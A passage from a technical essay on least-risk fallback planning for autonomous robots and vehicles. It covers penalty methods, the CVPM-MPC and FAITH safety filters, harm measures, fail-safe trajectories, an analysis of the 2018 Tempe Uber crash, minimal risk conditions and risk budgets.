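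Engineers want an exact penalty, meaning one that leaves the solution unchanged whenever some plan satisfies the original constraints. Suppose that each metre the car comes too close to the cyclist saves it 10 units of cost, and let ξ be the violation in metres. Under a linear penalty ρξ with ρ above 10, coming too close raises the total cost, so the car keeps its distance if it can. Under a squared penalty ρξ², the net cost ρξ² − 10ξ is lowest at ξ = 5/ρ, so the car always comes a little too close, by 5 centimetres if ρ is 100. *BP-MPC* (2023) combines a squared and a linear term, which gives an exact penalty if the linear weight is large enough. However, *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* gives an example in which a large linear term does harm, so making that weight enormous is not a safe solution.

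The weight that makes a penalty exact also depends on the bound. Suppose the delivery robot penalises only risk above α, with a weight of 700, and considers only deterministic policies. Under the 5% bound, creeping and parking scores −0.03 × 700 = −21 and the direct road scores 20 − 0.07 × 700 = −29, so the robot creeps and parks, which is the least risky choice. Under the 10% bound, creeping and parking scores 0 and the direct road scores 20 − 0.02 × 700 = 6, so the robot takes the direct road and breaks a bound it could have met. It would need a weight above 1,000 to avoid this.

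A planner can avoid choosing a weight by solving two problems in turn. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) describes a safety filter, a program that checks each input another controller proposes and changes it if necessary. The filter first computes the smallest total slack that makes the constraints satisfiable. It then holds the slacks at those values and picks the input closest to the proposed one. If the original constraints are satisfiable, the slacks are zero and the filter enforces those constraints unchanged. The slack calculation needs only the current state, so it can run while the other controller is still computing its proposal.

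However, Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that minimizing the violation over the next few steps may not bring the system back to safety. Their improved version tightens the constraints along the predicted path and adds a condition on the path's last state. With both changes, the measure of violation falls at every step, provided that the model is right and the system starts within a certain region.

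When constraints conflict, the controller also needs an order of priority among them. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, trained a simulated car to copy an expert driver while respecting an acceleration limit and a rule to brake for pedestrians. If a pedestrian appeared late, the car could brake hard enough only by exceeding the acceleration limit. With equal penalties on both constraints, the trained car collided in 14% of runs, compared with 18% for the expert. It had no collisions when the penalty on the acceleration limit shrank relative to the pedestrian penalty during training. The method in effect puts the pedestrian rule first, reducing violations of the acceleration limit second, and copying the expert third. The supporting theorem assumes that the pedestrian rule can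 be satisfied on its own, so it offers no guarantee when the car is already too close to stop.

### CVPM-MPC

Brüdigam and colleagues reject slack variables for safety constraints, because the slack competes with the other objectives in the cost function. Their controller, CVPM-MPC, keeps safety out of the cost function altogether. (The first four letters stand for "constraint violation probability minimization".) Before each optimisation, it decides which inputs to allow for the next step:

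- If no available input can lead to a violation, it allows all of them.
- If only some inputs rule out a violation, it allows only those.
- If no input rules out a violation, it allows only the input with the lowest probability of one.

An ordinary MPC calculation then optimises objectives such as speed and energy use over the full horizon, with the first input restricted to the allowed set. That set is never empty, so the controller always has a command to send. This method applies the two-stage rule at every step, without a risk bound. Brüdigam and colleagues consider it an advantage that nobody has to choose a bound. The drawback is that the operator cannot accept a small risk in return for a large benefit.

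Calculating the exact collision probability for every input would be slow, so the controller instead maximises the car's distance from the cyclist's predicted position. The collision probability falls as this distance grows, assuming that the cyclist's unpredicted movement is equally likely in every direction and that large movements are less likely than small ones.

In the main simulation by Brüdigam and colleagues, the car is a circle with a radius of 2 metres and the bicycle is a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres. At first, the bicycle can stray up to 0.15 metres from its predicted position in each tenth of a second, so keeping the two centres 2.95 metres apart rules out a collision. Three seconds in, the bicycle's possible deviation jumps to 0.9 metres and the safe distance to 3.7 metres. The car cannot reach that distance in time, so it gets as far away as it can, and the collision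 probability returns to zero within 0.2 seconds. The researchers repeated the critical step 2,000 times with random bicycle movements. The car hit the bicycle 144 times (7.2%), close to the calculated probability of 7.23%.

They compared this with two other kinds of MPC but did not simulate either. Robust MPC plans for the worst case. If it had been designed for a range of 0.15 metres, it would have found no solution when the range widened. If it had been designed for 0.9 metres, it would have stayed safe by passing the bicycle at a greater distance throughout. Stochastic MPC allows a small collision probability, so the car would have passed as close as that limit permitted, and the controller would also have found no solution once the range widened. This is a good argument for a rule that always returns an answer, but it does not show how much safer CVPM-MPC is than a stochastic controller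 that brakes hard when its calculation fails. The 7.2% was the lowest probability available from where the car already was, and a more cautious approach would have avoided it.

The main weakness of CVPM-MPC is that it minimises the probability of a violation only for the next step. Suppose the delivery robot has a 1% chance of an accident for each step it is stopped in live traffic, a 2% chance in the next step if it creeps, and a 3% chance in the next step if it takes the direct road. A one-step controller would stop, then stay stopped because it would face the same figures at each step. After sixteen steps, its total risk would be 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, the highest of all the robot's options.

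Brüdigam and colleagues give two reasons for the one-step limit. First, each extra step adds the bicycle's largest possible movement to the safe distance, which soon rules out most useful inputs. Second, a longer plan becomes invalid if the range of movement changes. They also provide a version that looks several steps ahead, which they expect to be more conservative. They note that the one-step controller can oscillate, moving away from its intended path when a collision becomes possible and returning when the danger passes.

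### FAITH

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) deals with longer horizons by learning how much harm each action will eventually lead to. It uses a harm function h(s), which is positive when the state s is unsafe and grows with the severity of the violation. The peak harm of a run is the highest value that h reaches. *FAITH* defines a state as feasible if some policy keeps peak harm at or below zero. The objective is to maximise return within that limit from a feasible state, and to minimise peak harm from an infeasible one. The dynamics are deterministic, so feasibility depends only on whether harm is avoidable and involves no probability or risk bound.

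The central component is a safety critic, a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the lowest peak harm still achievable after taking action a in state s. If s′ is the next state, the exact value satisfies

Q(s, a) = max{ h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }.

The peak is the greater of the harm now and the lowest achievable peak from the next state. A second network, the backup actor, learns to find the action with the lowest Q. Training discounts future harm, so Zhang and colleagues call the result a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate.

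A third network, the task policy, proposes an action a₀, and a filter network changes it if necessary. The filter learns to choose the action a that minimises

‖a − a₀‖² + λ · max(0, Q(s, a) + δ),

where δ is a safety margin. If the proposed action is predicted to be safe by at least δ, both terms are zero and the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the filter looks for a nearby action that is safe. If no action is safe enough, the second term is positive everywhere, and a large λ pushes the filter towards the action with the lowest predicted harm.

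Zhang and colleagues show how close it gets. Let a\* be the action with the lowest Q, and a_λ the action that minimises the loss. The loss at a_λ cannot exceed the loss at a\*, so λ times the difference in Q is at most ‖a\* − a₀‖². That distance cannot exceed diam(A), the greatest distance between any two available actions. Therefore

0 ≤ Q(s, a_λ) − Q(s, a\*) ≤ diam(A)² / λ.

If the only input is an acceleration between −1 and 1, the diameter is 2, and with λ = 100 the predicted peak harm is at most 0.04 above the minimum. With 29 inputs on the same scale, the squared diameter is 29 times larger, so λ must be 2,900 for the same accuracy.

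This is still a penalty method, but it avoids the main problem with payoff − λ × risk, where the λ needed depends on how much payoff is at stake and has no upper limit. In FAITH, the penalty competes with the distance from the proposed action, which has a known maximum, so one λ gives the same bound in every state. The bound is on predicted harm, which only approximates actual harm, and it assumes the loss is minimised exactly, which the trained networks only approximate.

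The task policy trains on reward alone, with its actions passing through the filter. It therefore learns to account for the filter's corrections without having to balance safety against reward.

The first experiment uses a double integrator, a point that moves along a line under an acceleration between −1 and 1. Positions between −1 and 1 are safe, but the reward is highest at −2 and 2. Some starts are infeasible. At position 0.9 with an outward speed of 0.8, for example, the point needs a distance of 0.8²/2 = 0.32 to stop, so even full braking takes it to 1.22. Of 4,096 test starts, 350 were infeasible. FAITH kept every feasible start safe and had the highest return of any method that did so. From infeasible starts, its mean peak harm was 0.1499, the same as for a controller computed analytically. A standard learning algorithm with a harm penalty of 100 in its reward also reached the lowest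 peak harm, so this experiment does not show that limiting harm requires a separate filter.

The filter's performance depended heavily on its weight, λ. When Zhang and colleagues cut the maximum λ to a quarter of its original value, almost no feasible start stayed safe, and mean peak harm rose to 0.3313. When they halved it instead, 99.99% of feasible starts stayed safe, but mean peak harm from infeasible starts was 0.1609, about 7% higher than with the original maximum. Testing only on feasible starts would have missed most of that difference.

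They then simulated a humanoid robot with 29 joints near protected regions that stand for the space people occupy. Harm was the depth to which any part of the robot entered a region. In Walking-Avoid, where the robot follows walking commands, FAITH kept 99.95% of runs safe and retained 97% of the return of an unfiltered controller. In Push-Avoid, something pushes the robot at the start of each run, sometimes so hard that it cannot stay upright without entering a region. The comparison is with filters that use a simplified model of the robot, at several settings:

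| Push-Avoid controller | Safe runs | Return | Mean peak harm in runs where every method failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 21.53% | 123.2 | 0.253 |
| Simplified-model filter, safest setting | 84.52% | 115.5 | 0.172 |
| Simplified-model filter, lowest-harm setting | 78.56% | 117.1 | 0.165 |
| FAITH | 85.45% | 80.0 | 0.153 |

FAITH had the highest safety rate and the lowest peak harm, but also by far the lowest return. Under a hard push, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the protected region. That is how a least-risk fallback should behave if the aim is to protect people, and Zhang and colleagues do not count a fall as unsafe. But FAITH was safe in only about 38 more runs out of 4,096 than the best alternative, which could be chance, and peak harm varied much more from run to run than between the filtered controllers. A physical robot also fell away from boxes after a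 strong push, but Zhang and colleagues report no safety or harm statistics for the hardware.

FAITH has no feasibility classifier, mode switch or separate recovery controller. Zhang and colleagues present this as a strength, and it does make the system simpler. It also means that no signal shows when the robot stops avoiding harm and starts limiting it. The critic could provide that signal, but the deployed robot runs only the task policy and the filter. If developers also ran the critic and the backup actor, a positive Q for the backup action would suggest that no safe action exists. If only the filtered action had a positive Q, that would suggest the filter had missed a safe action.

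*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that already computes such a signal. The system uses nearly the same pair of objectives but explicitly classifies each state as feasible or infeasible during training. Once deployed, it estimates feasibility in every state to decide how widely to sample possible actions, so it could report a change between feasible and infeasible states with almost no extra computation.

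### Probability, expected harm or peak harm

CVPM-MPC minimises the probability of a violation, and FAITH minimises its peak severity. These measures can favour different actions, and a third measure, expected total harm, can favour yet another. Suppose that a delivery robot on a crowded street has three ways out, and that its designers score a scrape as 2, a bump that bruises someone as 10 and a serious injury as 100:

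| Action | Chance of any harm | Expected total harm | Expected peak harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dart across the road: 5% chance of a serious injury | 5% | 5 | 5 |
| Squeeze past a pedestrian: 30% chance of a bruise | 30% | 3 | 3 |
| Follow a row of parked cars: four certain scrapes | 100% | 8 | 2 |

Darting across has the lowest chance of harm, squeezing past has the lowest expected total harm, and following the parked cars has the lowest expected peak harm.

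The operator's bound limits the probability of failure, so a planner that minimises this probability can report directly how far it exceeds what the operator agreed to. However, probability treats a scrape and a serious injury as the same failure unless the designers define failure narrowly. It also cannot rank policies once failure is certain. From an infeasible start in the double-integrator experiment, every policy leaves the safe zone and so has a risk of 1. The two-stage rule then chooses by payoff, which is highest at −2 and 2, so the controller would head further into the unsafe region when it should be braking. A planner that minimises probability therefore needs to compare policies by severity after risk and before payoff. Brüdigam and colleagues also suggest considering the severity of a collision when one is inevitable.

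Expected total harm accounts for both likelihood and severity, but somebody must decide how many bruises are as bad as one serious injury, and the choice of action may depend on the answer. If the designers scored a serious injury as 50 instead of 100, darting across would have an expected harm of 2.5 and become the best choice.

When outcomes are certain, minimising peak harm only requires people to agree on a ranking of harms from mild to severe, not on a number for each. But peak harm ignores how long harm lasts and how often it happens. A robot that scrapes ten cars has the same peak as one that scrapes a single car, and a robot already pressing into a protected region has the same peak whether it withdraws at once or stays. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) allows both kinds of measure in one ranked list, so a planner could minimise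 peak harm first and total harm second.

A severity measure is useful only if it reflects what people care about. FAITH's harm function measures how far the robot enters a region, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation leaves out impact severity and human injury. A slow brush against a foot could therefore count as worse than a fast blow that barely crosses the boundary. Keswani and colleagues use a harm function with only two values, −1 for a safe state and 25 for an unsafe one. Every run with a violation then has the same peak harm, and any preference among such runs comes from discounting, which favors later violations over earlier ones.

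A planner with an agreed risk bound can reasonably first minimise the probability of the failure the operator defined, then minimise expected harm, and then maximise payoff. If the possible failures differ greatly in severity, the operator should set separate bounds for minor and serious ones, so that the planner does not accept a 5% chance of a serious injury to avoid a few scrapes.

### When a tiny reduction in risk costs the whole mission

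Giving risk strict priority can be unreasonable. Kolobov and colleagues describe someone with an expensive concert ticket who remembers only on the day of the concert that it is in another city. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a connecting flight is far cheaper but might arrive too late. A sensible person takes the connecting flight, because missing the concert wastes only the price of the ticket. A rule that puts the chance of success first requires the jet. The delivery robot would have the same problem if the direct road had a risk of 0.081, because it would give up a payoff of 20 to reduce its risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

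Planning researchers have tried to make the trade-off between cost and the chance of success more flexible. In *GUBS*, Freire and Delgado propose a criterion based on expected utility that gives priority to reaching the goal without requiring the planner to maximise the chance of success at any cost. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* points out a practical drawback of this criterion, which is that the best action can depend on the whole history and not only on the current state. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel argue that neither strict priority nor a failure penalty lets the operator control the trade-off directly, because strict priority fixes it in advance and a penalty affects it only through tuning.

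The objection is weaker for a fallback than for ordinary planning. The traveller can decide what the concert is worth, but the robot's operator has already refused any risk above 5%. Nobody has agreed how much payoff would justify a risk of 8.1% instead of 8%, so the planner has no authority to make that trade. It is also usually easier to recover from lost payoff than from a safety failure, since someone can send another robot with the parcel.

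The objection does succeed when the difference in risk is smaller than the error in the estimates. If the planner's figures are accurate only to within one percentage point, it cannot tell whether creeping at 8% is safer than the direct road at 8.1%, and it would be giving up the delivery for nothing. A tolerance about the size of the error solves this and gives the operator the direct control that Roche and colleagues want. For example, the operator could specify that if the robot cannot keep its risk under 5%, it should stay within one percentage point of the lowest risk it can find and complete the delivery if possible. If abandoning the mission would itself injure someone, as it might for a vehicle carrying blood to a hospital, the operator should include that injury in the definition of failure rather than in the payoff.

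## Preparing a fallback before it is needed

A planner can choose the least risky action only from those still available, and a moving vehicle loses some of them every fraction of a second. If the planner starts looking for a fallback only after finding that it cannot meet its safety bound, good fallbacks may no longer be available.

### Braking distance and decision time

Suppose a car travels at v metres per second, takes t seconds to decide what to do, and then brakes at a metres per second squared. It stops after

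v·t + v² / (2a) metres.

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with firm braking at 7 m/s², the second term is 28.6 metres. If an obstacle is 40 metres ahead, the planner therefore has 11.4 metres, or 0.57 seconds, in which to decide. If it takes a full second, the car begins to brake 20 metres from the obstacle and hits it at √(20² − 2 × 7 × 20), or about 11 m/s (39 km/h). Braking is the least risky action in both cases, but it avoids the crash only if the planner decides within 0.57 seconds.

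At 20 metres per second, a vehicle travels 2 metres in the tenth of a second that Chatterjee and colleagues' planner had for most decisions, and 100 metres in the five seconds the planner had for its first.

### States with no way out

Well before the car in the second case touched anything, it could no longer avoid a collision. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision eventually follows whatever path the robot takes. Which states qualify depends on how the robot can move and how the obstacles move. *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle driving at a large wall at 100 km/h from 2 metres away. The set of such states grows quickly with speed. A car that can only brake, at 7 m/s², cannot avoid hitting the wall once it is within about half a metre at 10 km/h, or within about 55 metres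 at 100 km/h.

In these states the minimum achievable risk is 1, so a planner has to recognise them before it enters one, which requires predicting what everything nearby will do. If the planner assumes that pedestrians may move in any direction, a large share of the states near a crowd count as inevitable collisions. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, found that a robot avoiding all of them has to stop and wait too often. They instead estimate a collision probability for each state and let the robot accept a certain amount, which is another form of risk bound.

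Inria, the French computing research institute, describes a scheme called PassAvoid that doesn't promise to prevent every collision but guarantees "passive motion safety": if a collision is inevitable, the robot will be at rest when it happens. This guarantee is sensible for a slow robot in a corridor, where people can walk around it. It is much less useful for the delivery robot in live traffic, for which stopping was the riskiest option.

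### Accepting only plans that end safely

A planner can avoid most of this difficulty by starting a manoeuvre only when it already has a checked way out of it. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes such a planner for road vehicles. The car begins with a fail-safe trajectory, a path to a safe state that the planner has already checked. At each step, the planner looks for a desirable path that will still leave it a fail-safe manoeuvre at the next step. If it can't find one, it switches to the fail-safe trajectory it checked a step earlier.

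To check a path, the planner computes the area that each other road user could reach and confirms that the car stays out of it. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) applies this to a system made of many separate behaviours, such as following a lane or changing lanes. Each behaviour must supply a planned trajectory and a fail-safe trajectory, and a verifier tests whether the fail-safe trajectory avoids a collision under worst-case assumptions about other road users.

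In the example of the car at 20 m/s, a stationary obstacle is 60 metres ahead and the planner decides every half second. The car travels 10 metres in another half second and needs 28.6 metres to stop.

| Distance to obstacle | Distance after another half second | Can the car still stop from there? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 50 m | Yes | Drive on |
| 50 m | 40 m | Yes | Drive on |
| 40 m | 30 m | Yes | Drive on |
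| 30 m | 20 m | No | Carry out the stored stop |

The car stops with 1.4 metres to spare. A planner that only checked for collisions in the next second would not have predicted one until the obstacle was 20 metres away, and the car would have hit it at 39 km/h.

This relies on a property control engineers call recursive feasibility, which means that if the planner has an acceptable plan now, it will have one at the next step too. The current accepted plan consists of one step followed by a verified stop. After the car has taken that step, the verified stop is still available, so the planner has at least one acceptable plan even if its new search finds nothing. The same reasoning applies at every later step until the car is standing still.

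The guarantee holds only when its assumptions are true. If the obstacle can move in ways the prediction excluded, as when the cyclist in Brüdigam and colleagues' example suddenly has a wider range of movement, the stored stop may no longer be safe. The planner must also finish each cycle on time, and the brakes must perform as it assumed. *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (2024) deals with stops after electrical and electronic failures, when the car may have lost equipment that an ordinary stop relies on. It cites a 2016 conference paper, *Fail-safe motion planning of autonomous vehicles*, as earlier work on the problem. The plan must also end in a state that is safe to remain in, and *Tackling Occlusions* notes that a full stop does not always meet this condition.

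The designer must also choose how gentle the stored stop should be. At 3 m/s², passengers would feel little discomfort, but the car would need 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s and would have to abandon its intended path much more often. *Tackling Occlusions* describes this as a trade-off between comfort during the fail-safe manoeuvre and the probability of having to use it.

An ordinary risk bound does not provide recursive feasibility. For example, the delivery robot can meet its looser bound of 10% when it creeps forward and still have no acceptable plan if it reaches the bad state B. A stored plan is still useful then, because its risk is an upper estimate known before any search begins. RAMCP could start its own upper estimate at that value instead of at 1.

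### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from roughly 107 metres away, but never identified her as a pedestrian:

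| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
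| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions and lost the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to continue along their lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so and registered an emergency.

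Uber defined an emergency as one in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Uber said it added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

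After that second, the car braked as hard as both limits allowed if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. The designers had not provided for hard braking just to make an impact less severe. Braking therefore dropped from the strongest permitted to almost none once a collision became even narrowly unavoidable. A least-risk fallback would have braked hard whether or not the collision was avoidable.

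In Tempe, the one-second period ended 0.2 seconds before impact, with the car traveling at 40.5 mph. The alert sounded, and the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The operator did not brake until 0.7 seconds after impact. The car had slowed slightly before the alert, but only because it had planned a right turn at the next junction.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what braking could have achieved. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Tempe police found that it could decelerate at 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. It could just have avoided her if the brakes had reached full force instantly, which real brakes don't. At 7 m/s² it would have needed about 27 metres and struck her at a little under 20 mph. The jerk limit was the more serious restriction.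 Under it, the car would have taken 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 m/s², and would still have been travelling at about 35 mph on impact.

Stopping within both of Uber's limits would have taken about 42 metres. The car was that far from the collision point roughly 2.2 seconds before impact, while the system was predicting that a bicycle would stay in the next lane. A planner with a fail-safe trajectory would have had to check then whether it could still stop if that prediction was wrong. It might not have braked if its worst-case prediction assumed that everyone obeys traffic rules, because that assumption would have excluded a person crossing where signs forbade it.

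The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 3.5 seconds of the first detection would have stopped in time. This figure is cautious because the NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the 5.6 seconds available, even though a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at constant speed.

The car had another fallback, Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by Thatcham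 Research in Britain supports its results. In that test, which used a crash dummy and a bicycle, a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

That left only the operator to intervene, and the operator was looking down towards a phone for most of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It also concluded that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

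Uber resumed public testing on 20 December 2018 with a different design. It had shortened the one-second suppression in stages and then removed it, and the car now braked as hard as permitted even if that could only make a crash less severe. The jerk limit rose to 20 m/s³. Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on, and Uber moved its own radars to another frequency. The software could now predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, and it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed. Uber also put a second person in each car and installed a camera to monitor whether the person in the driver's seat was watching the road.

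In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian. The company also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression. However, by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car at 25 mph can stop in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph, so it can wait for better evidence before braking hard. The original worry about false alarms at higher speeds may have been reasonable, but suppressing the brakes was a poor response because the car could have slowed gently while it was still unsure what was ahead.

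### What counts as a safe end state

For road vehicles, the state in which a fail-safe trajectory ends is usually called a minimal risk condition. According to *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors based on Environmental and Vehicle Conditions* (2019), SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines this in J3016 as a condition to which a user or an automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European glossary, adds that the vehicle is stable and stopped. It lists reasons for entering this condition, including a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system and a driver who does not respond to a request to take over.

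A minimal risk manoeuvre brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets requirements for the two simplest types, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

*Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* notes that J3016 defines a minimal risk condition but gives no criteria for judging whether a particular end state is acceptable. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) also found the term ambiguous between an attainable and an expected condition. The attainable condition is the best state the vehicle can reach given its surroundings, its mechanical condition and the limits of its driving system. The expected condition ignores the limits of the driving system. If a car stops in a fast lane because its software cannot change lanes, it has reached the attainable condition but not the expected one. J3016 uses the attainable meaning, which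 oddly sets an easier standard for a less capable system. The expected meaning is better for approving a vehicle, but a planner on the road can only work with what is attainable.

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is now UN Regulation No. 185, with a companion technical regulation, No. 26. No. 185 will apply in every participating country that has not objected or opted out by the date it takes effect, under the procedure in a United Nations (2026) notice. An older regulation, No. 157, requires cars that keep their lane automatically with a driver on board to be able to stop if the driver fails to respond, according to a copy published by MarkLines.

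The new rules use the term "mitigated" risk condition instead of "minimal", which is more accurate, since nobody has shown that the stop minimises risk. They specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or exactly where it should end up. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and perhaps hazard lights. The examples range from stopping in lane or on the shoulder to leaving the highway or driving to the nearest parking spot.

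This flexibility leaves a gap in reporting. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal on the draft regulation, pointed out that manufacturers would have to report when a vehicle failed to reach the condition when necessary, but not when it reached the condition in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other road users on the way. A car stopped just beyond a blind bend could count as a success under such a rule.

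### Stopping in lane, pulling over or driving on slowly

Stopping in lane is the simplest option and needs the least from a damaged vehicle. It is most dangerous on a fast road where following drivers cannot see far ahead. A driver at 130 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 147 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until it is 100 metres away, the driver hits it at about 93 km/h. At 50 km/h the driver would need only 35 metres. Stopping in lane can therefore be reasonable on a city street and close to the worst choice on a motorway. It is also a bad choice on a level crossing or in front of a fire station.

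Pulling over takes the car out of traffic but requires more steps, each of which can go wrong. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* reserves parking for cases where the car still has enough steering, braking, propulsion and detection. Pulling over is most dangerous when the car cannot tell what is beside or beneath it, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian during a pullover in San Francisco in 2023.

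How long the car stays stopped matters as much as the manoeuvre itself. Suppose that stopping in lane carries a 0.1% risk of a crash during the manoeuvre and 0.2% for each minute afterwards, while pulling over carries 0.5% and then 0.01% a minute. Stopping in lane is safer if someone moves the car within about two minutes. After 20 minutes, its total risk is about 4.1%, compared with 0.7% at the roadside. If a failed side sensor raises the risk of pulling over to 5%, the break-even time rises to about 26 minutes. These figures are invented, but a planner that ignores waiting time will favour stopping in lane too often.

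Driving on slowly makes sense when the car is in a place, such as a tunnel or junction, where stopping would be much worse than stopping a little further on. The car still has to stop eventually, because a minimal risk condition is a stopped one. Driving on becomes the most dangerous choice when the fault affects the brakes, or when the car can't detect people in front of it. A car that can see only 10 metres ahead and needs half a second to react can stop in time from at most 32 km/h, and only if the obstacle isn't moving towards it. On a motorway, traffic coming from behind would close in on a car moving at 32 km/h almost as fast as if it had stopped.

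None of the three can serve as a default. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a stop made without analysing the vehicle's surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. It might end in a minimal risk condition, but so might any other manoeuvre. The planner should therefore keep updating its choice of fallback during the drive, with one for normal operation and one for each major fault. For example, it might choose the next lay-by if everything works and a stop in lane if the side sensors fail. Before the car enters a stretch of road, the planner should check whether any of these fallbacks would be acceptable there.

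### When the vehicle cannot stop

An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop where it is. *A POMDP for Optimal Motion Planning with Uncertain Dynamics* (Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues, 2010) describes work at NASA on emergency landings by damaged aircraft. The planner minimises the probability of failure over all the landing sites the aircraft might reach, rather than planning for a single goal. It takes account of terrain, weather and conditions at each site, and may route the aircraft through turbulence if that lowers the total risk.

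The first fallback for a damaged aircraft is steady flight. The work assumes that after the damage, an adaptive controller has already brought the aircraft into a stable trim state, in which its speed, climb rate and turn rate stay constant as long as the controls do not change. This gives the crew time, but they still do not know which manoeuvres the aircraft can perform. A turn that was routine before the damage may now make it lose control.

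The only way to find out which flight states are stable is to try small changes, and each one could cause a crash. In earlier work that Meuleau and colleagues build on, this testing could take up to 20 minutes of flight, most of it spent waiting for the controller to stabilise the aircraft. They propose testing only what might change the landing plan. Their model also links neighbouring flight states, so finding instability in one raises the estimated risk in those nearby. A planner that treated each angle of bank as independent could find the aircraft unstable at 20 degrees and still rate continuing towards 40 as worthwhile.

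Suppose the aircraft can reach a short runway using only turns that it has already tested, with a 10% risk of failure. A longer runway has a 3% risk but needs a steeper, untested turn. Testing that turn has a 2% chance of causing a crash, a 60% chance of showing that the turn is safe, and a 38% chance of showing, without a crash, that it is unsafe. The total risk of testing first is 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.10 = 7.6%, which is below 10%, so the test is worthwhile. If the chance of a crash during the test is instead 5% and the chance of a harmless negative result is 35%, the total is 10.3%, and the crew should head straight for the short runway.

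## Setting the risk budget after a fallback

A fallback determines only the next action. Once the delivery robot has crept forward, it is in either the good state G or the bad state B, and the planner needs a new limit before it can choose again. This limit is the risk budget, the part of the operator's bound that is left for the remaining steps. If the lowest achievable risk was already above the bound, the size of that budget is not obvious.

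### Why the budget changes at every step

Even a planner that has stayed within its risk bound cannot keep using the same bound throughout a run. Brázdil and colleagues show this with a short example for their planner, RAlph. The bound is 0.6, and an action leads to failure half the time and otherwise returns the agent to where it started. If r is the agent's risk after surviving the action, the plan's total risk is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × r, which is at most 0.6 only if r is at most 0.2. The budget therefore falls from 0.6 to 0.2 even though the agent survived.

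In general, the planner subtracts the risk that came from the outcomes that did not occur, and divides by the probability of the one that did:

new budget = (old budget − Σ probability × risk, over the other outcomes) / probability of the actual outcome.

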